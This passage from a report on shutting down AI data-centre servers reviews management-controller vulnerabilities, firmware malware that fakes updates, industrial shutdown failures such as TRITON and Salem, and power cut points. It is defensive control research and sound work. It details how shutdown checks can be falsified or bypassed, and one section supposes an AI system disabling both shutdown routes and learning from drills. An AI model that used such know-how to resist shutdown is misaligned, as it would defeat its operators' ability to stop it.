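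The voltage controls are another shared component. Eclypsium cites an experiment in which two researchers used a malicious software update to send 2.84 volts to processors rated for 1.52 volts, destroying two of them. Such an attack would stop the server by destroying its processors.

The risk from a shared network port usually begins with a mistake. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that if the BMC's settings reset, the controller may request an address on whatever network the shared cable reaches. The owner may not notice that it has left its protected network.

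Cloud companies that rent out whole servers have a further problem, because their customers legitimately control the operating system. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the company demonstrated in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could survive on such a server after one customer left and affect the next. A company that rents a server to run AI agents could therefore receive one whose BMC someone else had already altered.

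### Getting past the login

NVIDIA's security researchers examined a BMC firmware package that is common in data centres. They had no source code and worked from a copy of the finished firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The flaws included:

- small differences in response time that revealed valid usernames
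- encrypted passwords stored beside the keys that could decrypt them
- functions that let a logged-in user read and change the controller's memory
- a memory error in the login software that let an attacker run code before logging in

Several of these attacks required a BMC account, so a strong login would have blocked them, but exploiting the error in the login software required no account. The firmware also lacked standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit, including the random placement of programs in memory.

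The researchers gained control of the server's operating system from the BMC without any of the system's passwords. They also changed the server's firmware settings to disable Secure Boot, which checks start-up software. An administrator who used a controller compromised in this way to restart a hijacked server could not be sure the restarted server was clean. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, the firmware supplier, which produced patches and coordinated fixes with its customers.

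The flaw in AMI's software that attackers are known to have used, CVE-2024-54085, is a later one that lets them bypass authentication. The BMC could accept some requests without a password if they came from its own server, but it identified the source from information that the sender could falsify. An outsider could therefore pose as the server and create an administrator account. AMI had already repaired a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* leaves open whether that repair was incomplete or another change caused the new flaw.

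Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on an HPE server and an Asus server, and identified it in an ASRock Rack device by examining the code. A search found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable controllers on the public internet. That figure excludes controllers on private networks, which an intruder already inside an organisation could reach.

When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, it knew of no attacks. On 25 June CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting, making it the first BMC flaw listed there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the product. The listing shows that somebody used the flaw, but not what they did with the controllers.

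AMI issued a patch, but each server maker then had to build it into its own update, and each owner had to take machines out of service to install it. An owner can therefore remain exposed long after the original supplier has fixed a flaw.

### The scans of 2026

An older weakness has no patch because it is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard. During login, the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password to anyone who asks. An attacker can save that value and test password guesses against it without contacting the BMC again. Researchers documented the weakness in 2013, and the security company Lava searched the internet for it in May 2026. Of 36,872 exposed controllers, 24,650 gave out such values (The Hacker News, *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*, 2026). More than 30% of the values matched common passwords or the predictable ones that manufacturers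 print on a server's sticker.

Companies that rent out GPUs owned some of these controllers, including some in modern servers that still had factory passwords. A long random password would make the leaked value almost useless, so most of this risk comes from how owners set up the machines.

In August 2026, HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented flaws that changing passwords would not fix. Network World reported 123 confirmed flaws across eight vendors, most of them still without patches. Several let an attacker with no password run code on the server itself. Some controllers mishandled login steps sent in the wrong order, while others accepted unencrypted commands even after a session had been set up to require encryption. A fixed password that Supermicro had added to stop the leak in IPMI created another way in.

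Moore also estimated the share of controllers that an attacker could enter without cracking a password:

| Where the controllers are | Before the new flaws | With the new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| On organisations' internal networks | About 12% | About one in three |
| On the public internet | About 8% | 21% |

The internal figure matters more for a hijacked server, because an intruder on that server may already be inside the organisation's network. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that runZero's scans covered 86,000 controllers on the internet and 120,000 on internal networks. The internal networks belonged to runZero's customers, who may take more care than most organisations or may have sought help because they had problems. The percentages therefore describe those networks better than they describe data centres in general.

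The affected software includes OpenBMC, an open-source project. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), published in September, presents runZero's disclosure of critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. The flaws let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

### Replacing the controller's firmware

An administrator can change a stolen password, but altered firmware is harder to remove because it can interfere with the tools that would replace it. Manufacturers try to prevent its installation by signing their updates, so that the BMC can check the signature and reject altered code.

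On some Supermicro controllers, an altered update could pass this check. Each update contained a list of the parts that the signature was supposed to cover, and the BMC used the list before verifying it. An attacker could change the list so that the BMC checked the original code but installed different code.

Supermicro issued a first fix in January 2025, but researchers at the security company Binarly found a way around it. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes that bypass and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) examines the third set of fixes, from January 2026, and concludes that it stopped this kind of attack on the two motherboards tested, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F.

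An attacker would need enough access to the BMC to upload an update, so the flaw mainly let them turn temporary control into lasting control. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of one of the flaws, lists no known exploitation at the time of CISA's assessment.

Ivanov had two reservations about the final fix. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, although other checks now prevented a return to the vulnerable versions. And on the X13SEM-F, the new check ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the old one had run in a more protected area. An intruder with full control of the BMC might therefore be able to switch off the new check.

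### A controller that reported false updates

Intruders have used malicious BMC firmware in real attacks. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that hides in iLO, HPE's version of a BMC. Attackers had used it to wipe servers at Iranian organisations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* found no further information about the victims and no clear evidence of who was responsible.

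iLOBleed blocked firmware updates and reported that they had succeeded, as Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains. An administrator who tried to repair the controller would see the new version number while the old malware kept running.

HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about who was still at risk. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a customer posted a reply from HPE. It said that the malware used a flaw in iLO 4 that HPE had patched in 2017, and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. A member of Amnpardaz answered that patched servers were still vulnerable because attackers could reinstall an older version of the firmware, infect it and then appear to upgrade it. The iLO 5 had a setting to block such downgrades, but HPE left it off by default.

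Both accounts can be true, because a patch offers little protection unless the controller also blocks rollback to older firmware, as licensed AI chips must. Amnpardaz also said it had seen attacks on fully patched machines, including some with iLO 5, though it had found the persistent malware only on iLO 4. It later released a free scanner for infected controllers.

iLOBleed falsely reports that updates have been installed and gives a fake version number. Malware that can do this could also report that a running server is off, although nobody has described iLOBleed blocking a power-off. Administrators should therefore not rely on the BMC alone to confirm a power-off. A meter on a separately managed power outlet would provide independent evidence.

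### LoJack and LoJax

The commercial product most similar to a read-only fail-safe daemon is probably LoJack for computers, an anti-theft program from Absolute Software. Many laptop makers put a LoJack module in the firmware that starts the machine. Once the owner switches the feature on, this module writes a small program to the Windows disk at start-up. The program contacts Absolute's server and downloads the full tracking software. LoJack will therefore return even if a thief erases Windows or replaces the disk.

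ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes how a hacking group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear copied this arrangement. The small program in an old version of LoJack did not verify which server it contacted. Sednit altered a few tens of bytes to make it contact the group's server instead of Absolute's. Many antivirus programs ignored the altered program because LoJack was a legitimate product.

The altered program ran in Windows and would not have survived a reinstallation of the operating system. Sednit therefore wrote a firmware module that restored the program every time the computer started. The group imitated LoJack's firmware module, so it did not need to take over the original. ESET found the malicious module on at least one computer. This was the first known use of such malware against a real victim. Most targets of the wider campaign were government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern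 Europe.

Sednit could install the module because the memory chip that held the firmware was writable. Intel's chipsets had settings to block such writes, but the computer's own firmware had to turn them on. The tool that ESET analysed would have failed on a modern machine with those settings turned on. A recovery program kept in firmware can still be overwritten if the chip is unlocked, and an intruder's code can persist there just as the owner's does.

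Absolute said that recent versions of LoJack did not have the weakness. To remove Sednit's module, an owner had to rewrite the firmware chip or replace the motherboard.

Secure Boot would not have helped, because it checks software from outside the firmware chip but not the chip's own contents. ESET recommended Intel Boot Guard, which starts the checks in hardware. A correctly configured machine would then not have started after the change. That is acceptable when the aim is to keep hostile software from running, although somebody would still have to repair the computer.

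### What each defence covers

Signed firmware keeps an intruder from installing altered code if the signature check covers everything the controller will run. The Supermicro case shows that this can be hard to achieve. The controller also needs rollback protection. A signature doesn't protect against mistakes in the genuine software, such as AMI's faulty login.

**A hardware root of trust** is a component that nobody can alter and that checks the first software to run. Its protection depends on what happens after that first check. On Supermicro's X13SEM-F, Binarly's altered code ran whether or not the root of trust was on. Ivanov still recommends turning the feature on where the hardware supports it, because it can block other attacks.

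A one-way interface would let the server send the BMC its temperature and other readings, but not commands or firmware. This addresses a hijacked operating system more directly than the other defences do. The owner would then have to update the BMC over the management network. The BMC's software would also have to handle malformed readings safely, because an intruder could still choose what readings the server sends. On existing servers, administrators can come closer to this by turning off local functions they don't use.

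**An isolated management network** keeps most outsiders away from the controllers. NVIDIA advises owners never to connect BMCs to the internet. A 2023 CISA directive requires US federal agencies to restrict these interfaces to an internal network or, preferably, to put them behind a separate access control. Isolation does not protect the connections inside the server, and one hijacked BMC can be used to attack others. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could use a single controller to send continuous reboot commands to every vulnerable BMC on the same part of the network. Data centres often buy thousands of identical servers, so one flaw could make all their remote off-switches fail. Blocking traffic between controllers would limit the spread of an attack.

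These measures work better together. Signing and a root of trust protect the controller's code, while the other two reduce the number of people and programs that can reach it. An administrator who has lost control of the BMC can still cut the server's power through a separately managed outlet, though networked power equipment has flaws too. A data processing unit could block the server's ordinary network traffic in the meantime.

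### NIST's draft for AI data centres

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on the security of AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, rank threats to firmware among the most significant these centres face. They warn that malicious firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled, and even after the disk is replaced. Their account of BMC weaknesses relies on NVIDIA's tests.

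The draft places BMCs on out-of-band networks connected to a "management zone", a part of the data centre that only administrators should use. It recommends a hardware root of trust together with "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions for each request. Under this approach, a BMC would not give messages from its own server the special treatment that led to the AMI flaw.

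Guo and Tomlinson also classify AI agents as possible insiders because of their autonomy. An operator who accepts that would not give an agent the passwords to the BMCs of the machines it runs on, even if the agent's job was to maintain them.

Two of the draft's other recommendations affect shutdown less directly. It recommends that a person approve actions with serious consequences, such as putting a new AI model into service, and that workflows be fault-tolerant, so that when one server fails, the others take over and a training run lasting weeks can continue. Fault tolerance is useful when hardware breaks, but if an intruder controls the whole job, switching off one server may only cause the others to repeat its work. The administrator would also need to stop the scheduling software, or else power off every server in the job.

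The draft gives no procedure for an emergency shutdown. It covers the computing equipment and leaves power, cooling and the building to separate work, so it does not explain how an operator should cut the electricity if the BMCs fail. The draft is intended as groundwork for later guidelines.

### How often a power-off would fail

Engineers judge a protective system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Estimating this for a BMC would require counting the real takeovers in which an administrator ordered a forced power-off, and how many of those orders failed. The security tests provide neither number. They show that an intruder can take over certain controllers, but the researchers did not set out to measure whether the power-off command would still work during an attack.

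A simple formula shows what is missing. Let r be the chance that the intruder controls the BMC before the administrator acts, b the chance that an intruder with that control blocks the order, and h the chance that the order fails through an ordinary fault. The probability of failure is then

rb + (1 − rb)h

If b is 50% and h is 0.1%, the order fails about 17% of the time when r is one in three, and about 0.6% of the time when r is 1%. The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured.

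Moore's figure of one in three for internal networks is the share of controllers that an attacker could easily enter after reaching them over the network. It is not an estimate of r, because an intruder on a particular server might have no route to its BMC or might not think to attack it. But some intruders could get in through the internal connections, which a network scan does not test.

Intruders may also not want to block a shutdown. The attackers behind iLOBleed wiped servers, and Eclypsium's main scenario is an extortionist who keeps turning them off. In those cases the intruder abuses the off-switch, so the switch fails the fifth test. An AI system that wanted to keep running would have the opposite aim, so past attacks are weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

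Operators could measure h fairly easily by recording the result each time they force a server off. About 300 attempts without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate of ordinary faults was below 1%, and about 3,000 would do the same for 0.1%, if the attempts were independent and typical. Operators should check the server's electricity use after each attempt, because a count based on the BMC's own reports would include any shutdowns it falsely reported as successful.

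Measuring r and b would take a hostile exercise in which one team starts with full control of a server's operating system and tries to keep the server running, while another tries to switch it off through the BMC. Eclypsium already recommends including BMCs in such exercises. The exercise would also have to record how much warning the first team had, because with a week to prepare, it could alter the BMC's firmware long before anyone sent the shutdown order.

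## Accident and attack records of independent shutdown systems

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and rocket makers have used separate shutdown equipment for decades, and investigators have examined several cases in which it failed. Their reports describe complete installations in real emergencies. Most of the evidence about computers comes from prototypes and security tests, and nobody has counted how often a management controller fails to switch off a hijacked server.

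In a chemical plant, an ordinary controller runs the process by opening valves and adjusting heaters. A separate safety instrumented system shuts the process down if conditions become dangerous. Its sensors take readings, a safety controller compares them with set limits, and a "final element", such as a valve or circuit breaker, physically stops the process. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), safety controllers often have several main processors and watchdogs that look for internal faults. Their designers also plan how they will fail, so that the worst case is known in advance.

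A management controller or data processing unit sits beside a server much as an independent shutdown system sits beside the equipment it protects. Both can fail at any step between detecting the danger and stopping the machine. The Salem and Chernobyl reactors and SpaceX's Starship rocket had trouble with the final element, the part that physically carries out the shutdown. The dispute over Toyota's throttle concerned fault detection, and the TRITON malware attacked the safety controller.

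### Salem's two breakers

At Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, electricity holds the control rods above the reactor core. If the current stops, the rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction. The current passes through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods.

Each breaker had an undervoltage coil, which opened the breaker when the coil lost power, and a shunt trip coil, which opened the breaker when the coil received power. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage coils, while the operators' manual control used both.

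On 22 February 1983, with the reactor starting up at 20% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system ordered a shutdown, but both breakers stayed closed. The operators had noticed the falling water and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, according to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant's staff investigated the manual shutdown but overlooked the breaker failure, although control-room data showed it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. They restarted the reactor, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. This time 25 seconds passed before the manual shutdown.

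The latch in the undervoltage mechanism had jammed in both breakers. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The agency had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. It fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest until then.

Salem replaced the worn mechanisms and changed the wiring so that automatic shutdowns also used the shunt coils. In July 1983 the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* required the same wiring change at other pressurised-water reactors with such breakers. It also required plants to find the cause of every unscheduled shutdown before restarting, to test safety equipment after maintenance, and to test the shutdown system while the reactor was running.

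The undervoltage coil trips the breaker when a signal disappears, as a heartbeat mechanism does, while the shunt coil trips it when a command arrives. A cut wire would trigger the undervoltage coil but disable the shunt coil. Using both protects against more kinds of fault than duplicating either one, although both still depend on the same breaker.

At an NRC meeting about the findings, W. Kerr asked how adding a different shutdown mechanism would solve a problem of poor maintenance and management. A different mechanism would probably not jam in the same way, but the same staff could neglect it too.

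### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

Salem had two breakers in case one failed. The benefit of the second depends on the probability that both fail when needed, called the pair's probability of failure on demand.

Take a channel, meaning one complete route from sensor to breaker. Suppose it develops a dangerous fault that its self-checks cannot detect once per million hours on average, and staff test it every year and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. It then rises steadily until the next test, so its average over the year is half its final value:

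λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.44%

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T is the number of hours between tests. The formula is a good approximation when λT is small. It assumes that emergencies are equally likely at any time of year.

If either of two channels can shut the plant down, both must be faulty for the shutdown to fail. For independent channels, the chance of this just before the annual test is (λT)². The average of a squared quantity that rises steadily from zero is one third of its final value, so:

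(λT)²/3 = 0.0026%

Multiplying 0.44% by 0.44% gives 0.0019%, which is too low. If staff test the two channels together, both are most likely to have hidden faults late in the year, and the multiplication does not account for this overlap.

The second channel appears to make the system about 170 times as reliable. But if 10% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, most of that improvement disappears. Calling that share β:

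((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.0021% + 0.0438% = 0.046%

The first term covers separate faults that happen to overlap, and the second covers common-cause failures. With common causes included, the second channel makes the system only about ten times as reliable, and common causes account for more than 95% of the remaining risk. Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would reduce the total failure probability only to about 0.044%. Halving the share of each channel's failures that have common causes, to 5%, would reduce it to about 0.024%.

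In the NRC's model of the Salem events, the first half of the shutdown system has a 0.15% chance of failing. If it fails, the second half has a 19% chance of failing too. The chance that both fail is therefore about 0.03%, roughly 130 times what it would be if the two halves failed independently.

In the model of the actual events, both breakers fail and there is an assumed 10% chance that the operators do not shut the reactor down by hand. After allowing for the plant's other defences, the NRC estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage for each event.

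### Chernobyl's rods

The control rods at Salem worked once the current stopped, but at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, inserting the rods could briefly speed up the reaction they were meant to stop.

The reactor, a Soviet design called the RBMK, used its control rods both to adjust power in normal operation and to shut down in an emergency. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the neutron-absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed this water out of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction near the bottom of the core sped up until the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds because water in the narrow channel slowed the rod.

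Engineers call this effect a "positive scram", a scram being an emergency shutdown. Its size depended on the state of the core. It was most dangerous in the conditions of 26 April 1986, when the operators were running a test with nearly all the rods withdrawn and the top and bottom of the core were reacting almost independently.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls the insertion of the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but says nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. The flow of cooling water was also falling, which let more steam form, and in this reactor steam sped up the reaction.

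Engineers had found the positive scram three years earlier at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised to correct the rods, but did not. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

In 1986 the advisory group said that an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines would have saved the reactor if the operators had not blocked it. By 1992 it thought that this shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods. Having several triggers gives little protection if they all start the same faulty action.

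Soviet engineers told the group that they had since replaced the rods with ones that left no column of water beneath them, and cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They had also added 24 fast safety rods that take effect in under 2.5 seconds. Before the accident, operators could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting wires between accessible terminals, but afterwards a bypass required two keys.

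Using the same rods for routine control and emergency shutdown was itself a weakness. The operators had raised them to keep the reactor running, which left the rods badly placed for an emergency. An operator of AI servers could create a similar conflict by using one management controller for both everyday maintenance and emergency shutdown, since a change made for maintenance may leave the shutdown route unready. Shutdown also needs testing in the conditions where it is most likely to be needed, because a drill on an idle server, like inserting rods into a stable reactor, could miss a fault that appears only under strain.

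### Forty seconds over the Gulf

Large rockets carry explosives that can destroy them if they leave their planned path. On Starship, an onboard computer decides whether to detonate the explosives, without waiting for a person. A NASA official told the space journalist O'Callaghan that a human operator typically needs three to five seconds to decide, whereas an automatic system needs milliseconds.

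Starship lost engines and then its steering on its first flight, on 20 April 2023. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), wrote to SpaceX that the safety system had issued a destruct command and that the rocket broke up after "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds (Foust, *Starship after the dust settles*). The tumbling rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico by then, so the debris fell into the sea.

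SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Musk said the explosives had taken far too long to rupture the tanks and that the rocket needed more detonation cord. He also thought the thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped break it up. If these accounts are correct, the computer and the detonators worked, but the charges were too weak for a rocket of that size.

Public evidence about the cause of the 40-second delay is limited. SpaceX investigated under the FAA's oversight, and the FAA accepted its findings. Fortune (2023) reported that the law barred the agency from releasing parts of the report. The published summary lists 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system, but does not explain the delay.

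SpaceX fitted larger charges, which appeared to work when the system triggered again on the second flight, in November 2023, after controllers lost contact with the upper stage, according to OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023). One successful use is encouraging but is little evidence of how often the new charges would fail.

The equivalent mistake for a computer would be to measure how quickly a shutdown command leaves the controller but not how long the machine keeps running afterwards. The third of the five tests is that the action ends within a known time, so an operator has to time the shutdown until computation or communication has stopped.

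### The dispute over Toyota's watchdog

In a car with an electronic throttle, a sensor measures the position of the accelerator pedal and a computer controls how far a motor opens the throttle. Toyota's controller had a main processor for this work and a second chip that monitored the main processor. The main processor also had a watchdog timer.

The watchdog became an issue in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a crash, brought by the driver, Jean Bookout, and the representative of the estate of her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, who died. According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the watchdog could not detect when a major task, one of the programs sharing the processor, had stopped. A regular timer signal restarted the countdown whether or not those tasks were still running.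 The task that controlled the throttle could therefore stop without triggering the watchdog.

Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. It had already defended its throttle electronics in 2011, after NASA studied them for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code, and investigators exposed vehicles to electromagnetic radiation, according to Lexus Enthusiast (2011). The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. Work Truck reported that the only known causes were sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats. Toyota welcomed the findings and described the study as rigorous.

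That statement came more than two years before the trial, so it does not address Barr's specific criticism of the watchdog. The jury found against Toyota, and the two sides then settled. Barr's and NASA's findings are partly compatible, because a watchdog can be badly designed even if the software it monitors has never caused a crash. A flaw in the watchdog also does not prove that the throttle software failed in this car.

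A better watchdog restarts its countdown only after every essential task reports that it is working. NHTSA considered requiring a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. An override does not need to detect why the throttle is open, but it would fail along with the throttle control if both relied on a task that had stopped.

An authenticated watchdog could have the same weakness if the software that fetches its tickets kept running after the device's main task had stopped.

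### TRITON

In 2017 investigators found malware in the safety controllers of an industrial plant in the Middle East. CISA's analysis calls it HatMan, but it is better known as TRITON. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon models, which had a physical key switch with separate positions for normal running and reprogramming.

The attackers first took over a computer on the safety network. From there they loaded a program into a controller and used a flaw in its firmware to gain the highest privileges, which let them read and change the controller's memory and run their own code. CISA found that the compromised controller would accept their commands whatever the position of its key. The key could no longer block commands because altered firmware handled them.

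The plant shut down safely. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests that the attackers may have caused the shutdown by accident while learning how the system worked. CISA thought they had very likely also developed malware for the plant's ordinary control system. That malware could have made the process dangerous while TRITON stopped the safety system from responding. SecurityWeek reported an early view from the security company CyberX that Iran was probably responsible, but an FBI notice later grouped TRITON with Russian attacks on industrial equipment.

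Schneider Electric published a way to detect and remove the malware. The changes to the firmware existed only in the controller's working memory, so a full reset erased them, but an attacker who still controlled the other computer could have installed them again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and lock it away, to display an alarm whenever the switch was in program mode, and to keep laptops from other networks off the safety network unless staff had cleaned them first.

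CISA did not consider the controllers' built-in security an effective defence. The controllers' access lists identified computers only by network address, so they would still have accepted the compromised workstation. Newer models required signed programs, but the workstation held the certificates for signing them.

### Why an attacker breaks the formula

The reliability calculation does not fit TRITON because it treats faults as random and unrelated to the emergency. An attacker can disable the safety system and then cause the emergency. The chance that the system fails in that emergency may be close to 100%, even if the equipment almost never breaks by itself.

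The attacker also changes β, the share of failures with a common cause. Two channels with different worn parts will probably fail at different times, but if they run the same firmware, one flaw can disable both at once. β is then close to 100%, and the second channel adds almost no protection. Channels from different manufacturers, with different software and separate passwords, would force the attacker to do more work, but nobody has a reliable way to express that extra work as a percentage.

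Even rare attacks can cause most shutdown failures. Suppose that one demand in 100 comes from an attacker, and that there is a 50% chance the attacker has already disabled both channels. The two-channel system in the example would then fail on about 0.55% of demands instead of 0.046%. Better latches or a third identical channel would hardly reduce that risk, because nearly all of it would come from the attacker.

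### Missed shutdowns and spurious trips

If any one channel can trigger the shutdown, the system is less likely to miss an emergency but more likely to shut down by mistake. Requiring several channels to agree has the opposite effect. The table uses the same failure rate and annual test as before. It also assumes that each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, that staff clear the signal within a day, and that all faults are independent.

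| Channels | Chance of missing an emergency | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44% | Once in 10 years |
| Two, either can trip | 0.0026% | Once in 5 years |
| Two, both must agree | 0.87% | Once in about 18,000 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.0077% | Once in about 6,000 years |

Three channels with a two-vote rule perform well in both columns but require more equipment. The very long intervals would be shorter in practice, because a power surge or a software error could give several channels a false signal at once. Guillotine's rule that any three of seven administrators can order a shutdown involves the same choice, with people in place of channels.

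A spurious shutdown can destroy working equipment. In May 2017 a safety officer destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes after launch because contact had been lost. According to O'Callaghan, the company later traced the lost signal to a programming error in ground equipment. A shutdown triggered by a missing heartbeat will also sometimes stop a healthy machine because of a fault elsewhere.

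People can also decide against a shutdown because they fear it will cause damage. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, and independent reports suggest that hundreds died. The rocket had a destruct system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that officials chose not to use it because debris might hit valuable buildings near the launch site.

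Staff are also more likely to bypass a system that often raises false alarms. An operator of AI servers who loses a week of training to a false shutdown may lengthen the heartbeat interval or raise the alarm threshold. A milder first response, such as slowing the chips or isolating the server, gives staff less reason to do this.

### What proof tests can reveal

A proof test makes a shutdown system carry out its protective action, or as much of it as is practical, to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. More frequent tests reduce T in the formulas. Testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the single channel's failure probability from 0.44% to about 0.04%.

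This assumes that each test finds every fault. If the yearly test could find only 90% of them and the rest stayed hidden until a complete overhaul after ten years, the average would be

0.9 × 0.44% + 0.1 × 4.4% = 0.83%

The small share of faults that the test misses would therefore account for more than half the risk.

At Salem, testing the manual control would not have revealed that the automatic route had failed. The manual control used both coils, so it would still have opened the breakers, and they would have seemed to be in order. The NRC afterwards required plants to test the different trip mechanisms independently. An operator who can switch off a server through both its management controller and a separate power outlet should likewise test each one separately.

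Tests can also wear out equipment, and the NRC asked plants to identify any required tests that made safety worse. Restarting a server is less destructive than firing a rocket's explosives, but frequent power cuts can damage disks or interrupt work. Operators can test a few randomly chosen machines at a time, provided the machines are similar enough for the results to apply to the rest.

Routine tests would not have found some of the faults in these cases. The rods at Chernobyl could have passed an insertion test in a stable core, because their design error appeared only in unusual conditions. Starship's detonators could have passed a firing test. Finding these faults required analysing the whole design or trying the complete action at full scale.

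An attacker who has compromised a safety controller may be able to make it pass a shutdown test. An independent measurement would expose a false report, but it would not expose malware that allows test shutdowns and blocks real ones.

### An adversary that learns

The five cases show more about how to build a shutdown system than about how often one will fail. They became well known because something had gone wrong or a court had to decide whether it had, and nobody has compared them with the number of shutdowns that worked. They therefore can't provide a failure rate even for ordinary accidents, let alone for cases where a hijacked computer tries to stay on.

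Some of the engineering lessons, such as checking the physical result of a shutdown, apply to any adversary, but repairs are less durable against one that learns. A new latch at Salem solved the problem with the old one because a mechanical fault does not adapt, whereas an attacker who finds one route closed can try another. CISA warned that the public samples of TRITON could help other groups build similar attacks, and that its makers could adapt it to use the signing certificates on newer systems.

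Salem's operators also succeeded because their second route, the manual control, still worked and nothing tried to disable it during the 25 seconds they needed. An AI system that understood the arrangement might interfere with both routes before doing anything to alarm the operators, or behave normally until it found a way to interfere with them. Regular drills could show it which signals come before a shutdown and how long staff take to respond. Operators can limit this by varying the timing of drills and keeping the plans and results on machines the system cannot read.

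An adversary that is still learning a system will make mistakes. The shutdown at the TRITON plant prompted the investigation that uncovered the malware. If the staff had treated it as a nuisance and restarted the plant, as the staff at Salem did after the first breaker failure, the attackers could have tried again with a better understanding of the controllers. An operator who finds that an AI server has shut down without explanation should keep it isolated and save the evidence until someone has found the cause.

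## What happens when a data centre's power or network is cut

No computer runs without electricity, whatever has happened to its software. If a server's management controller stops responding, or the owner no longer trusts it, someone can still cut the power. But engineers design data centres to keep servers running through a power failure, and the backup equipment works the same way when the failure is deliberate.

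### Six places to disconnect

The utility's cables usually enter a substation on the site. From there the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a cabinet of electronics connected to batteries, and then through circuit breakers to the outlets in each rack. If the utility's supply fails, the batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Many servers also have two power cords, each fed by a separate route.

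| Where to cut | Who can do it | Does it depend on software? | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power command | An administrator with access to the management controller | Yes, the controller's | An intruder in the controller, or a later command to start again |
| Switched rack outlet | An administrator over the network, or anyone who can pull the plug | Only when someone operates it remotely | A second cord in another outlet |
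| Circuit breaker | Trained staff at the panel | Usually not, though some breakers accept remote commands | A second route through another panel |
| Emergency power-off button | Anyone in the room | Usually not | Faulty wiring, or equipment outside the button's zone |
| Utility feed | The grid company, or staff at the site's substation | Sometimes, because grid companies can switch remotely | Batteries and generators |
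| Network link | Network staff, or anyone who can reach the cable | Turning off a port does, but pulling the cable does not | A second carrier, a wireless link or the management network |

A cut between the batteries and the server stops the server within a fraction of a second, provided it disconnects both of the server's power cords. Guillotine's cable switches would make the cut there. A cut on the utility's side of the batteries only starts them discharging.

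An emergency power-off button usually sits near the door of a computer room and trips the breakers that feed it. It has to disconnect the batteries' output as well as the mains, or the servers will keep running. In many installations the button sends current to trip coils, like the shunt coils at Salem, so a broken wire can disable it without anyone noticing until the next test. Wiring the button so that a broken wire trips the breakers would cause more accidental blackouts.

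### Ninety minutes in Strasbourg

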